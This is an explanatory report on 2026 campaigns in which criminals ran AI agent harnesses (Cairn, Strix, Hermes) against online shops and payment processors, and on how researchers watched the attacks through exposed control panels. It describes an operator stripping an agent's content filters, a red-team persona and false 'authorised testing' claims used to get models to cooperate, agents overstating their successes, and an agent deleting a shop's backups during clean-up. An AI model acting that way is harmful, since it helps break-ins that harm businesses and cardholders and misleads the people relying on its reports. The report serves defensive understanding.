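# AI-agent break-ins at more than 100 company websites, reported in October 2026

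## What was reported in October 2026

On 19 October 2026, Reuters and the security company NorForge reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI to attack more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks, and had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Software agents built on commercially available AI models did nearly all of this, probing each site for a weakness and trying to exploit it. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who found the campaign, estimated that it had used roughly $5,000 worth of AI, or about $50 per successful break-in. Satter (2026) published these figures for Reuters in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* and named several of the companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere.

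### Agents, harnesses and break-ins

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text, but cannot visit a website or run a program on its own. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. For example, it may request a web page, read the response, choose what to try next, and continue until it reaches the goal or somebody stops it. The software around the model, called the harness, makes this possible by supplying the task, tools such as a browser or command line, and a memory of what the agent has already tried.

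The hacker used Cairn, an open-source harness that anyone can download and run. It sets several agents to work together on one problem. The person who runs the agents, called the operator, controls Cairn from a web page called the panel. The operator enters a target and a goal there, such as a shop's web address and an instruction to gain control of its server, and Cairn treats them as one project.

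AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. An agent uses tokens for every page it reads and every command it writes, so probing a website for most of a day uses a great many. Fagerland's $5,000 is an estimate of that bill and excludes the hacker's time and any spending on servers.

Much of the reported activity looks from the outside like penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists, often called a red team, to attack its systems and report the holes before a criminal finds them. The specialists use the same techniques as an intruder, but they have the owner's permission. A tool that is good for testing is therefore also good for break-ins, and a researcher who comes across somebody's Cairn panel has to work out which it is being used for.

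In this report, a breach is unauthorised access to a site or server, whether or not the intruder copied anything. Reuters could not establish how far these breaches led to data theft. Intruders often plant a webshell, a small program on the web server that lets them run commands there later. A webshell is one form of persistent access, a hidden way back into the system. A skimmer is a script that an intruder adds to a shop's website, usually near the checkout, to copy customers' card details as they pay.

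### From 22 September to 19 October

The events that led to the discovery began with a different campaign. On 22 September, *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) described thefts of card data from online retailers going back to July. Eyal Sela, director of threat intelligence at Gambit Security, had been tracking the operator, who used three open-source harnesses, including Cairn.

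Three days later, on 25 September, the hacker in the Reuters story began using AI agents to attack e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. NorForge was not watching yet, and Fagerland found the first panels about a week later, so the start date presumably comes from records kept by the hacker's panels.

Gambit's findings prompted Snorre Fagerland, who signs his NorForge work with his first name alone, to look for unsecured web interfaces. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains that harnesses like the ones Gambit had listed often come with such interfaces, and that operators frequently leave them open to the internet. From around 2 October he found Cairn panels with Shodan and Censys, two search engines that catalogue machines connected to the internet. At first only a handful opened without a password, but repeated scans soon turned up more.

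Some of the panels were empty, some looked like demonstrations, and many seemed to belong to legitimate red teams, who were exposing their own clients' weaknesses to anyone who found the panels. After excluding these, Fagerland was left with more than 20 panels that he judged likely to be malicious. As far as he could see, all of their operators were after money.

Fourteen of the panels had enough in common for NorForge to group them under one label, AIA0001 (AIA stands for "AI Activity"). This was by far the busiest group, and its language, targets and scale match those of the hacker in Satter's account. Its projects covered a broad range of organisations. A typical task, which NorForge translated from Chinese, concerned working shops in the four countries with traffic of between 200,000 and 1.5 million, presumably visits per month. An automated browser had already confirmed that customers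 could place orders at these shops, so someone, or more likely other software, had filtered the targets before the agents received them. Snorre thought the aim was to gain persistent access to shops and payment systems and make money from it later.

Fagerland followed the work through the first half of October. Reuters' count of attempted sites dates from late in the week before publication, so from about 16 October, three weeks into the campaign. Three weeks is about 500 hours, so if failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, around 55 attempts must have been running at any given moment, or four on each panel. The true figure could be a good deal lower, because agents may have dropped hopeless targets early, but even half that number would be far more than one person could handle at a keyboard.

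NorForge published its findings on Monday 19 October, and Reuters, which had received them in advance, ran its story the same day. Fagerland told Reuters he had assumed hacking agents would need at least some supervision, but no longer thought so. Cairn's author, who goes by le1xia0 on social media, acknowledged a message from Reuters but did not immediately answer its questions. In a recent post on X, they had written that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that any such use was not their intention. That statement is compatible with Snorre's description of the software as a general problem-solving engine that moves step by step from a starting point towards a defined goal. Penetration testing is one thing people do with it.

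The trade press began covering the story on 20 October. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reported that at least three separate actors had abused Cairn to gain persistent access and steal money. Satter had already reported that, besides the Chinese-speaking hacker, one hacker had stolen a large batch of credit-card data and another had tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

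### Who found what

NorForge found the panels and watched the attacks. It withheld the victims' names and the panels' addresses, with good reason. An open panel showed which companies were under attack, what weaknesses the agents had found, and in some cases working passwords and access keys, which anyone with the address could have used.

Reuters journalists identified the companies by going through the hacker's Cairn activity, independently of NorForge, and then approached them for comment. The list of victims therefore rests on Reuters' reading of the hacker's records, with support from the few companies that replied. The records are decent evidence because they were working notes that the hacker apparently didn't know anyone else could read, which gave the hacker less reason to exaggerate than a criminal boasting on a forum would have. But an agent can report a success it did not have,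 and an entry in a project log is weaker evidence than a statement from the company.

Snorre counted over 1,100 projects for AIA0001, somewhat fewer than the number of sites in Satter's Reuters story. A project usually has one target, so Reuters most likely used a later count, but projects and sites are not quite the same unit and the two figures need not match exactly.

More importantly, Satter and Snorre also differ on how many people were involved. Satter wrote of one hacker throughout. Snorre treated AIA0001 as a cluster of activity and referred to whoever is behind it sometimes as an actor and sometimes as a group. The habits shared across the fourteen panels could be those of one person or of a small team using the same scripts. The headlines used "one hacker", which is a reasonable reading but less certain than the rest of the story. "Chinese-speaking" is an inference from the language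 of the instructions and does not establish where the operator lives or whom they work for. Snorre saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on any of the malicious panels, though he added that such actors presumably know how to secure a dashboard.

Gambit's earlier work prompted the search reported in October. Satter presented its case and NorForge's as separate. Gambit worked from a server that the card thief had used to stage attacks, while NorForge worked from open panels. Both operators wrote their instructions in Chinese, ran Cairn and went after online shops, but similar tools are poor evidence of a common owner when they are free to download. Satter also did not identify the card thief whom Fagerland observed as the operator in Sela's report.

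### Developments up to early December

Some of the attackers' panels stayed online past the day of publication. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge was working with Reuters to notify the affected organisations and get the malicious panels taken offline. Some had remained accessible during the investigation, and their removal depended on their hosting companies. It is unclear how that effort ended. As of early December, no arrest or takedown seems to have been reported, and NorForge does not appear to have published a follow-up.

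Attacks with the same family of tools continued in the meantime. On 30 November another security company, SOCRadar, reported that it had found an operator's server open on the internet, containing agent logs, scripts and stolen data. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes how the operator first screened 188 merchants' web domains to learn which payment processors, the firms that handle card transactions for shops, received customers' full card numbers. Then, between 17 and 25 November, the operator ran 28 assessments of 26 payment and affiliate providers with Strix, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing.

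Three processors lost card data: one in Spain, one in Britain and one that serves the Russian market. The stolen data contained 737,793 distinct card numbers, a total that *737,793 Payment Cards Found on Server Linked to AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) also reported. Of these cards, 400,250 had not yet expired. The operator also had the CVV, the short security code that shops ask for in online purchases, for 184,965 of the 737,793 cards. SOCRadar had not seen the data on sale, though the operator had arranged it in the format that dealers in stolen cards use. SOCRadar notified the victims without naming them in public.

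The choice of target is new. A skimmer on one shop's site collects the cards of that shop's customers, whereas a processor holds cards from many shops, including shops that no one has ever hacked. There is little evidence that the theft was a sequel to the October campaign, although AIA0001 seemed to be collecting access to payment systems for later use. SOCRadar had only medium confidence that Cairn was involved in extracting the cards, and it did not attribute the theft to any known group. ThreatRoundup gives low confidence for the operator's identity.

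## The earlier card-theft campaign documented by Gambit Security

The theft of 737,793 cards in November followed a similar campaign that began in July 2026 or earlier. One operator used AI agents to attack online retailers and a few much larger companies, and took at least 600,000 card records. Gambit's account of the campaign, *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers* (Sela, 2026), prompted Snorre Fagerland to look for open panels. Gambit had better material than NorForge had in October because its researchers got hold of the operator's own server with the stolen data still on it.

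### The staging server

Intruders rarely attack from their own computers. They rent or hijack another machine, called a staging server, to store their tools and the data they steal. According to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the card thief had left their staging server open on the internet, as other operators later did with their Cairn panels. The server contained more than the panels did, including the operator's typed prompts, the attack tools and the card data.

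Sela's team reconstructed the campaign from three kinds of evidence. The server held the stolen data and the tools used to take it. The team also confirmed breaches on live websites, where some skimmers were still running, and through the records of scanning services, which showed skimmers that had since gone. For the rest, it relied on logs and on what the agents had written about their own work.

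The agents' own accounts are the weakest of these. Sela acknowledged that such claims may turn out to be wrong, but said Gambit used them because it had checked a substantial part against the stolen files and the live sites and found that part accurate. Where the team could not check a claim, it relied on the claim together with logs of the attack, such as a server's response to a successful request or a listing of the files an agent had reached.

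The claims Gambit could check mostly involved visible traces, such as a skimmer on a public page or a database on the staging server. An agent that only looks around a company's internal system may leave neither, so the good record of the checkable claims is only partial evidence for the others. The attack logs help because they record responses from the victim's server, which are harder for a model to get wrong than a summary written afterwards. Sela called the report interim and expected a few errors, but also estimated that the real campaign was larger than the one described.

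The campaign was probably larger than the surviving records show. Between 10 and 15 September the operator launched 105 attack projects in Cairn, but someone deleted 57 of them before Gambit could analyse them, which left 48. Over the same six days the agents compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees". That implies a success rate of more than half if all 27 came from the surviving 48 projects, or about a quarter if they were spread over all 105. Neither rate is exact, because more than one project can target the same company and because a compromise "to varying degrees" may mean anything from one exposed account to full control of a server.

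The Reuters story of 19 October, reprinted in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), puts the number of breached companies at 25. It is unclear why this is lower than Gambit's count. Reuters may have used a different version of the count or left out two of the weaker cases, but the difference matters little. The title of Gambit's report is a bigger problem, because the agents attacked hundreds of retailers but Gambit could identify only somewhat more than a hundred breaches, even counting every infected site it later linked to the campaign.

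### Strix, Cairn and Hermes

The operator gave each of the three harnesses a different job. Strix searched for weaknesses, Cairn carried out break-ins, and Hermes coordinated the campaign and took the operator's instructions.

The operator used Strix for the broad, repetitive scanning, running it 146 times against 138 hosts (single machines or web addresses) between 23 and 31 August. The runs totalled 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours of clock time, so on average about three were going at once, and each took a little over four hours. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, writes that the operator favoured shops that ran their own custom software, judging them more promising, and on one occasion loaded 301 possible targets together with an instruction to look only for serious flaws. The preference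 for custom software makes sense because outside researchers look for holes in the popular e-commerce packages that thousands of shops share, and publish fixes, whereas a shop's own code may never have been read by an outsider.

Cairn then used some of the Strix reports as starting points for attacks. It worked on a target for hours, until it reached its goal, ran out of time or the operator stopped it. In one completed project, a flaw in a login page let the agent read the shop's database, including the one-time codes that protect accounts when a password leaks. The agent used a code to enter the administration pages and from there took control of the server. It then moved to other machines inside the company, found the keys to the company's cloud account and shop software, and, according to Antipov, decrypted the stored card numbers.

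Each step in that sequence is familiar to security specialists. Sela stressed that the harness chose each path as it went along, so the attacks mostly differed from one victim to the next. This makes them harder to detect, because defenders often catch an intruder by recognising the pattern of an earlier attack. When the agents got in, they usually did so in less than a day, and often in a few hours.

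Hermes is a more general agent. It keeps a memory between sessions, runs jobs on a schedule and can write new "skills", which are stored instructions for particular tasks. On this server it had 121 skills, 78 of them for attacks, and it loaded a persona, written in Chinese, that cast it as a red-team operator. The human operator had also added a skill for removing Hermes's own content filters. Hermes ran on a Claude model from Anthropic, while the other two harnesses ran on Chinese models. Hermes launched the intrusion jobs, gave them tactical guidance and sometimes hacked a target directly.

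The operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes across 260 sessions, an average of seven or eight per session. Sela put the number at only a few per target. At five per target, that would be about 390 targets, which fits the description of hundreds of retailers under attack. The prompts were short instructions in Chinese. In many, the operator just told the agent to read a vulnerability report and get started, and in one the operator asked whether there was "anything worth doing here".

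In one of the other prompts, the operator asked for reassurance that the code added to a shop's order-confirmation page did not stand out. In another, the operator objected that the agent had put a script in the wrong place on a page. So the operator inspected the skimmers and understood web pages well enough to correct the agent's work, even though the agents did the long hours of probing by themselves.

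### Stolen cards, skimmers and deleted data

The 600,000 card records came from two companies, and all were for unexpired cards. US banks had issued 488,372 of them, or 79%, according to Antipov, which implies a total of about 618,000. The rest belonged to customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Britain, New Zealand and other countries. Gambit passed the details to organisations that warn the issuing banks, so some of the cards may have become useless before anyone could make purchases with them.

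These records came in bulk from the two companies' systems, so the figure seems to exclude whatever the skimmers collected from shoppers on other sites. A full count of stolen cards would be higher by an unknown amount.

The number of sites with skimmers is less certain. In the opening summary, Sela counts the websites of five companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, reported that Gambit had confirmed skimmers at 19 of the named victims and on more than 100 other websites. Antipov and InternetUA give the same numbers. All three were relaying Gambit's findings, so they are not independent confirmations, but they are unlikely to have all misread the same figure. The five may be an early count that stayed in the summary of an interim report, or a count of a narrower group of cases. Five is the safe minimum, and the real number of infected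 sites is probably well over a hundred.

The agents hid the skimmers where a shop's staff would have little reason to look, such as in the standard script files that many websites load or the tags that connect a site to Google's services. Their method depended on the access they had. Constantin noted that restoring a clean copy of one US wine retailer's site did not help, because the agent had left a scheduled job that put the skimmer back every two minutes.

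Besides retailers, Sela lists a Fortune 500 hospitality company, a major US airline and a large industrial distributor among the companies where the agents gained "some level of access". That phrase is broad and does not establish that the airline lost customer data.

The agents also destroyed data, partly on instruction and partly by accident. Hermes had an instruction to delete the original payment details from a shop's Magento database once it had copied them. Magento is a widely used program for running online shops. The deletion was presumably meant to hide the theft, and it would make it harder for the shop to work out whose card details had been stolen.

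According to Antipov, the agent's clean-up at a bicycle retailer deleted 180 database tables, including backups that the shop's administrators had made. The agent had created temporary tables in the shop's database to process the data it was stealing. When it tried to remove them, it selected tables by name and matched far too many.

The operator had little to gain from deleting the tables. A skimmer earns money only while the shop is taking orders, and losing 180 tables will prompt the shop to investigate. A person would probably have caught the mistake by reading the list before confirming the deletion, but nobody read it. Sela wrote that deletion or clean-up by the agent had disrupted companies' operations in "some of the breaches", so the bicycle shop may not have been the only business affected. A thief who only wants to copy card numbers can now wreck a victim's business by accident.

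### Whether one operator ran both campaigns

The timing raises the question of whether the two campaigns are linked. Gambit published its findings on 22 September, after contacting many of the victims and starting to take down the operator's infrastructure. It had help from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that warns the owners of compromised machines, and from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. By 25 September, the day the 100-company campaign began, InternetUA was reporting, based on information from Cloudflare, that the attacker kept setting up new servers.

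The trail roughly fits an operator who had just lost a server and was rebuilding on new ones, but it also fits a card thief who carried on as before while someone else started up. Knudsen (2026), in *Brukte KI til å angripe 100 selskaper*, reported in Norway on 6 October that the attacks in Gambit's case were still going on, which is consistent with either explanation. Anyone searching the news could confuse this headline with the Reuters story, but its 100 companies are the ones the card thief attacked in September, whereas the 100 in the Reuters story are companies that the October hacker actually broke into.

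Both operators wrote in Chinese, ran Cairn, targeted online shops and kept their instructions short. Together these similarities are some evidence of a link, but none of them is rare. CloudSEK, another security company, found the exposed working files of a Chinese-speaking operator who was also motivated by money and also ran Hermes, along with several other agents. That operator managed the agents through the messaging app Telegram and targeted cryptocurrency organisations as well as any vulnerable systems that turned up. In the November card thefts that ThreatRoundup describes, the operator also used Strix and probably Cairn.

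The similarities are stronger evidence of a link if few Chinese-speaking criminals were using Cairn against shops at the time, but nobody has a good estimate of how many were. Most of NorForge's malicious panels fell into a handful of clusters. If those clusters included all such criminals, a match on language, tool and target would be fairly strong evidence. But Snorre could see only the operators who had left their panels open, and most of the AI-harness interfaces found in the searches required a login.

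The card thief installed skimmers and copied card databases straight away, whereas AIA0001 seemed to be collecting access to use later. The card thief launched about 17 Cairn projects a day in mid-September, against nearly 60 attempted sites a day in the October campaign. At least a quarter of the September projects seem to have led to some kind of breach, compared with about one in twelve of the October sites. Successful break-ins often took the card thief's agents only a few hours, but took around 23 hours in the later campaign.

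One person could still have run both campaigns, having decided to work on a larger scale. Strix had searched some of the card thief's targets for weaknesses before Cairn began, which alone would raise the success rate and shorten the work, and Gambit's definition of a compromise may have been looser than NorForge's. The absence of Strix and Hermes from NorForge's findings is also weak evidence against a single operator, because NorForge was looking at Cairn panels, which don't necessarily show what other software the operator runs elsewhere. AIA0001's tasks appeared to come from an automated feed. Hermes, which launched the card thief's intrusion jobs, could supply such a feed, but so could a simple script.

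There is a stronger reason to doubt that Gambit's operator and AIA0001 are the same person. Fagerland observed a card thief on another panel, and the Reuters story in Claims Journal lists that thief separately from the Chinese-speaking hacker. If the thief was Gambit's operator, then by Fagerland's account the operator and AIA0001 are different people. But the story does not make that link, and stealing credit-card data is a common crime, so this evidence is only suggestive.

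No primary source appears to conclude that the two campaigns had a common operator. According to Constantin, Gambit did not tie its case to any named group or country. Snorre Fagerland profiled AIA0001 by its language, hosting and targets, but did not link it to the operator in Gambit's case. This is some evidence against a match, because he had read the earlier report, was grouping panels by shared details and had good reason to mention one. But the panels may not have held the data that would reveal a match.

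The published evidence is consistent with a single operator, but two seem more likely. The two companies could probably settle the question by comparing their data. Gambit has the card thief's tools, prompts and server records. NorForge has task texts from the panels, at least one of which gave full access to the place where an attacker stored stolen data. If the files stored there included the card thief's custom skills, or if the same access keys appeared in both companies' collections, that would be much stronger evidence of a single operator than a shared language and the use of the same free program.

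## How NorForge watched the attacks through exposed control panels

Gambit's researchers had only one server to study, but they named the harnesses they found on it, which let Snorre Fagerland search for them.

### Searching for open panels

The search engines Shodan and Censys repeatedly connect to addresses all over the internet and store the responses. Cairn panels are ordinary websites that look much alike, so a researcher who has seen one can search for the others. Snorre did this over a few days. Among the harnesses that turned up, Cairn was one of those that users most often left open.

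The panels were probably open because Cairn has no login. The developer slabb (2026), in *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login*, read the source code and found that Cairn ships without any check on who is connecting. slabb then used four commands to start a copy with the attack mode off, and could read all of the agents' notes. An operator who sets up Cairn in much the same way on a rented server, without adding protection, has a control panel that anyone can open. An open panel is therefore weak evidence that its operator was unskilled.

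Fagerland says he went looking for the panels and was lucky only in how many he found, though *Dentro Cairn* (Fadda, 2026), an Italian account, says he came across them by chance. Amazon's threat-intelligence team had looked through one before he did. It discovered an open Cairn server on 10 September, twelve days before Gambit published, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026). The server's operator was attacking universities in East Asia, and the case became public only in November.

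### What a visitor could read

For each project, Cairn keeps a shared page of notes that Snorre calls a blackboard. The agents use it to record everything they discover and what they have decided to try next, and the operator can add hints. Every agent on the project works from these notes, so they have to be fairly complete. From them, Fagerland could read the original instruction, follow the attempts in order and see whether the project met its goal. One project that he followed from start to finish, against a major US online retailer, ended with a webshell on the shop's site.

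The notes also contained passwords and access keys. Radar Digital reported that NorForge identified hundreds of these secrets and ran them through an automated checking tool, which classed 11% as valid. That is roughly 20 to 110 working credentials, which anyone who found the right page could read. The true number may be higher, because such tools mostly recognise keys for well-known services and usually can't test a password for a shop's own administration page. But some of the secrets may have belonged to the attackers, since one operator had pasted the login for their own store of stolen data into a task.

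### Telling criminals from testers

Testers and criminals run the same software, so Fagerland had to judge each panel by what was on it. A statement that the owner had agreed to the test would not have proved that it was legitimate. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, described a separate group of Cairn users studied by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The group opened its instructions with a claim, in Chinese, that every job was authorised security testing, and each operation produced a file declaring that the client had approved the work. The claim was meant to get the AI models to cooperate, but it could also have misled a researcher who skimmed the panel.

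The choice of targets is better evidence. A tester works on systems that a client has named and stops at an agreed point. AIA0001's typical task covered shops chosen for their traffic and working checkouts, and no client would order a test like that. With more than 1,100 projects in the group, an innocent explanation is hard to imagine.

Panels with only a few projects are harder to judge. A freelancer looking for flaws to report for a reward could leave similar traces, and a criminal who had just installed the software could look like someone trying a demo. Snorre called the 20-odd panels "likely malicious", which seems about right. Misjudging a few of the small panels would change the total but hardly affect what NorForge learned about AIA0001.

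The panels that Fagerland set aside as legitimate also put the testers' clients at risk. He wrote that a "considerable number" of red-team operations were in the open, and declined to name them. Their results were on a public page, presumably while many of the holes were still unfixed, so a criminal who ran the same search would not have needed agents to find them. The clients could do little about it, as most of them probably didn't know which software their testers used or where it ran.

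### The AIA0001 cluster

NorForge grouped the malicious panels mainly by the targets, language and instructions found on them. Satter put the total at about two dozen, 14 of which NorForge attributed to AIA0001. Those 14 held an average of about 80 projects each. Most of the targets were in the United States, Japan and Australia. Canada was also on the task's list of countries, but Snorre did not count it among the main ones.

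The group also seemed to prefer one hosting network, AS56594, which belongs to Cgi Global Limited. A shared host is weak evidence that the panels had the same owner, because the network has many customers and criminals tend to tell each other which hosts leave them alone. Matching instructions are stronger evidence, though people can copy or sell them. If someone had been selling these, the fourteen panels could have had several owners. There is no sign of that, but NorForge called the panels only "likely associated" with the group.

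NorForge rated its confidence that the cluster's activity is malicious as high, and the targets and webshells support that rating well. The rating does not cover how many people were involved or where they were.

### What "Chinese-speaking" supports

Satter reported that the instructions behind this label set out the hacker's preferred tactics in fewer than 100 characters. Someone in mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or almost any large city in the world could have written them. The hacker could also have used a translation program to mislead investigators, but had little reason to if they didn't expect anyone to read the instructions. The label is therefore probably right about the language, but it doesn't establish the hacker's nationality or a government's involvement.

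In two other Cairn cases, researchers had evidence beyond language. Greig reported that the operator in Amazon's case wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China and Singapore, and had set the timestamps to China Standard Time. Zeljka Zorz (2026) added in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* that the universities were all outside mainland China, and that Amazon drew on the project settings and the AI's output as well as the prompts. Even so, Amazon only called the operator "Chinese-nexus", a term that security companies use for a link to China that may fall well short of government employment.

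Unit 42 describes the other case in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), and concluded with moderate confidence that the Chinese-speaking operators were collecting intelligence. They attacked at least 19 organisations, including seven in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. A human-rights group has very little for a thief to steal. AIA0001's targets suggest a financial motive instead, since someone who wants card payments would look for a busy shop with a working checkout.

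Other cases cast doubt on Snorre's assumption that state-sponsored hackers would secure their dashboards. The operators in Unit 42's case had a login page on their panel, but the operator in Amazon's case had none. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, from the security company VULONE, describes a China-linked operator who ran 66 intrusions against government and industry targets from a single exposed server.

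The case for a financial motive therefore depends on the targets. That seems enough for AIA0001, though NorForge inferred from the kind of access the agents sought that the hacker planned to make money later. The hacker could also have done other work for someone else, such as a government, and a panel full of shops wouldn't show it.

### How far the count of 100 companies can be trusted

Most of the breaches in the count appear to be based on an agent's report that it had met its goal. The reliability of such a report depends on the goal. If the task is to find a serious flaw, the agent has to judge what counts as serious and may be too generous. If the task is to gain lasting control of a server, the agent can test its access by running a command there. AIA0001 mostly seemed to want lasting control, so its reported successes are probably more reliable than those of an operator with vaguer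 aims. Radar Digital reported a success rate of about 10%, with a warning from NorForge that the groups had different criteria for calling an operation complete.

An agent can still misread a server's response or describe a partial success as a full one. Satter allowed for this in the story's most impressive example, in which the agents moved from a well-defended application to a forgotten control panel. He wrote that they "reported leveraging" a weakness there to run commands on the server.

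Some of the breaches are supported by better evidence than the agent's own reports. According to Radar Digital, NorForge looked at a number of the attacked sites directly and found the intruders' access tools in place. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses also acknowledged incidents to Reuters, and Cummins was still investigating.

Four confirmations out of more than 100 is a small share, but Satter reported no denials, which is some evidence for the agents' claims. If half of the claimed breaches had never happened, and companies were equally likely to answer Reuters whether or not someone had broken in, the chance that the first four clear answers would all be confirmations would be one in sixteen. Companies may not have been equally likely to answer, since a busy company that found no breach might just ignore the message. Still, it would be surprising if most of the agents' claims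 were false.

Reuters also reviewed the Cairn activity and reached much the same conclusions as NorForge. Its review adds less on this point because it used the same records, including any false reports of success.

The count may also be too low. An agent that read a shop's customer database but failed to plant a webshell may have been recorded as a failure, even though that is a breach by any ordinary definition. Some attempts were still running when Reuters took its figures. The hacker may have deleted projects, as the card thief in Gambit's case apparently did, or may have had other panels behind a login. The figure also counts companies, some of which own several sites. "More than 100" is a fair description of the evidence, though it includes some false successes and probably misses some real breaches.

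Fagerland could have watched only part of the campaign live, although Satter's opening describes a researcher who watched the break-ins happen. Fagerland found his first panels about a week after the attacks began, so he could have watched for about two of the three weeks, and for less time on panels he found later. If the successful break-ins were spread evenly, he must have learned of roughly 30 of the first 100 from the records afterwards.

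Watching a panel live is much like reading it later, because either way the researcher relies on what the agents wrote. But a researcher watching live can visit the hacked site while the webshell is still there and save the agents' notes before anyone deletes them. NorForge had the least chance to check the first week's breaches this way.

The gap between NorForge's 1,100 projects and Reuters' 1,200 sites amounts to less than two days' work at the hacker's pace, so a slightly later count would explain it. The counts would also differ if the hacker tried the same shop twice, which would add a project but no site, or covered several shops in one project, which would add more sites than projects. The typical task that Snorre translated uses the plural "websites", which may mean that some projects started from a list, or only that a script pasted the same introduction into each one. Both figures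 are minimums, so the real gap could be wider or could vanish.

### Watching and warning

At the rate of the October campaign, the agents were breaking into about five companies a day while Fagerland read their notes. Warning every target would have been hard for him, and most of the attacks were going to fail anyway. Warning only the five or so companies breached each day would have been more manageable, at least for a small team with some help.

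The argument for waiting is that warning victims could also alert the hacker. If several victims closed their holes at once, the hacker might wonder why, put a password on the panels and carry on, and then nobody could warn later victims. This is a good reason to keep quiet in public, but a weaker reason not to tell a company privately about a webshell on its server, because companies regularly find and remove webshells and an intruder expects to lose some. It is unclear when NorForge sent its first warnings. By the day of publication, it was working with Reuters to notify the affected organisations, and Deere and SharkNinja had already acted. For some companies, the first warning may have been a reporter's request for comment, which is easy to mistake for a scam.

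NorForge's redactions protected the victims from casual readers, but less so from anyone willing to repeat the search, since the report named both the software and the search engines, and slabb's article about the missing login followed a day later. But staying silent would also have done harm, because the red teams whose clients were exposed needed to know about the problem, and a public report was the only way to reach those NorForge could not identify.

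AIA0001 preferred a single hosting network, so taking the panels offline could have been easy if the host cooperated and close to impossible if it didn't. A takedown stops strangers from reading the victims' passwords and interrupts the agents, but any webshells the agents have already planted stay in place, and the hacker may have kept a copy of the list.

The researchers could have used the login in the operator's task to open a store of stolen data and perhaps see what that attacker had taken. But in many countries, using someone else's password to enter a server is a crime, even if the server's owner is a thief. Reading a page that requires no password is legally much safer, though the law on that varies too. Checking stolen keys falls somewhere in between, because a tool usually finds out whether a key works by trying it. VULONE, at least in its title, claims to have hacked its operator's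 infrastructure, while Satter describes Fagerland as only looking over the hackers' shoulders.

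## How the Cairn agents broke into a site

Cairn's agents decide what to do next using the notes that Fagerland read on the open panels, so a reader can follow how an attack developed as well as how it ended.

### A search from an origin to a goal

The project's documentation, oritera's *Cairn*, describes the software as meant for problems that have a known starting point and a clear test of success, but no known route between them. One of its examples is mathematical proof, where the mathematician knows what to assume and what to prove but has to find the steps. In a penetration test, the starting point is usually a web address, the goal might be control of the server, and the steps depend on the site's flaws.

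Each project begins with an origin and a goal. The origin can be just an address, but the operator can add anything they already know. Mirko Zorz reported that in one of Unit 42's cases, the task included the addresses of a semiconductor supplier's remote-access gateways and the shared passwords for several of its sites.

From the origin, Cairn builds a chart of facts and intents. Snorre explained that a fact is something an agent has discovered, and an intent is what it has decided to do next. For example, an agent may discover that a shop's login page runs an outdated program and decide to look for known flaws in that version. Carrying out the intent produces another fact, even if it is only that the idea didn't work. These entries make up the blackboard, and a hint from the operator takes effect when the agents next read it.

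Three pieces of software run the cycle. A server stores the chart, and a dispatcher reads it, assigns tasks and records the results. The workers, which are the AI agents, run inside a container, a sealed-off environment that the dispatcher creates for each project. Each worker receives a written prompt and returns its answer in a fixed format.

oritera lists three types of task. Bootstrap comes first and is a direct attempt to solve the whole problem, which may be enough for a badly protected site. If it isn't, a worker receives a "reason" task. It reads the entire chart, judges whether the project has met its goal and, if not, proposes new intents. Other workers then receive "explore" tasks, in which each claims one intent, carries it out and reports one fact. After that, a worker reads the chart again and the cycle repeats.

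slabb ran the bootstrap step on a harmless copy, with a stand-in for the AI model, and the log recorded a result three seconds after the step began. With a real model and a real target, it can take far longer.

The cycle ends when a worker judges that the project has met its goal, when the agents run out of ideas or time, or when the operator stops them. The operations that Unit 42 studied lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

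### From a list of shops to a webshell

In the 100-company campaign, the hacker filtered shops for traffic and a working checkout before Cairn received their addresses. The hacker checked the ordering process with Playwright, a program that controls a web browser and that developers normally use to test their own sites. An automated feed then seems to have passed the shops to the panels.

The filters make sense for someone who wants payment data, though this explanation is a guess. A shop that can't take orders has no card payments to steal. The lower traffic limit removes shops with too few customers to be worth a day of AI time, and the upper limit removes the biggest retailers, which usually have their own security teams. Filtering with a browser script clearly saves money, because a script costs almost nothing to run compared with an agent.

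Some victims don't fit the filters. SharkNinja told Reuters that the hack hit a standalone site with only product support information. That site presumably had no checkout. Either the hacker had other lists, or the agents started at a company's shop and ended up on another of its sites.

The hacker's instruction was fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, about the length of two or three English sentences. It could be that short because Cairn has built-in prompts that describe to the model how the project works, and because current models already have extensive knowledge of website testing. A short, general instruction also works for almost any shop, so a script can paste it unchanged into a thousand projects.

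Then the agents began probing, which took about 23 hours on average when they succeeded. In Amazon's university case, a failed operation took 148 actions, one after another, over about 16 hours, or one every six or seven minutes. At that pace, 23 hours would be enough for about 210 actions. The real number could be quite different, because the two campaigns may have used different models and because several workers can act at once. Some of the 23 hours may also have been waiting time, if a panel had more open projects than the hacker's AI accounts could serve.

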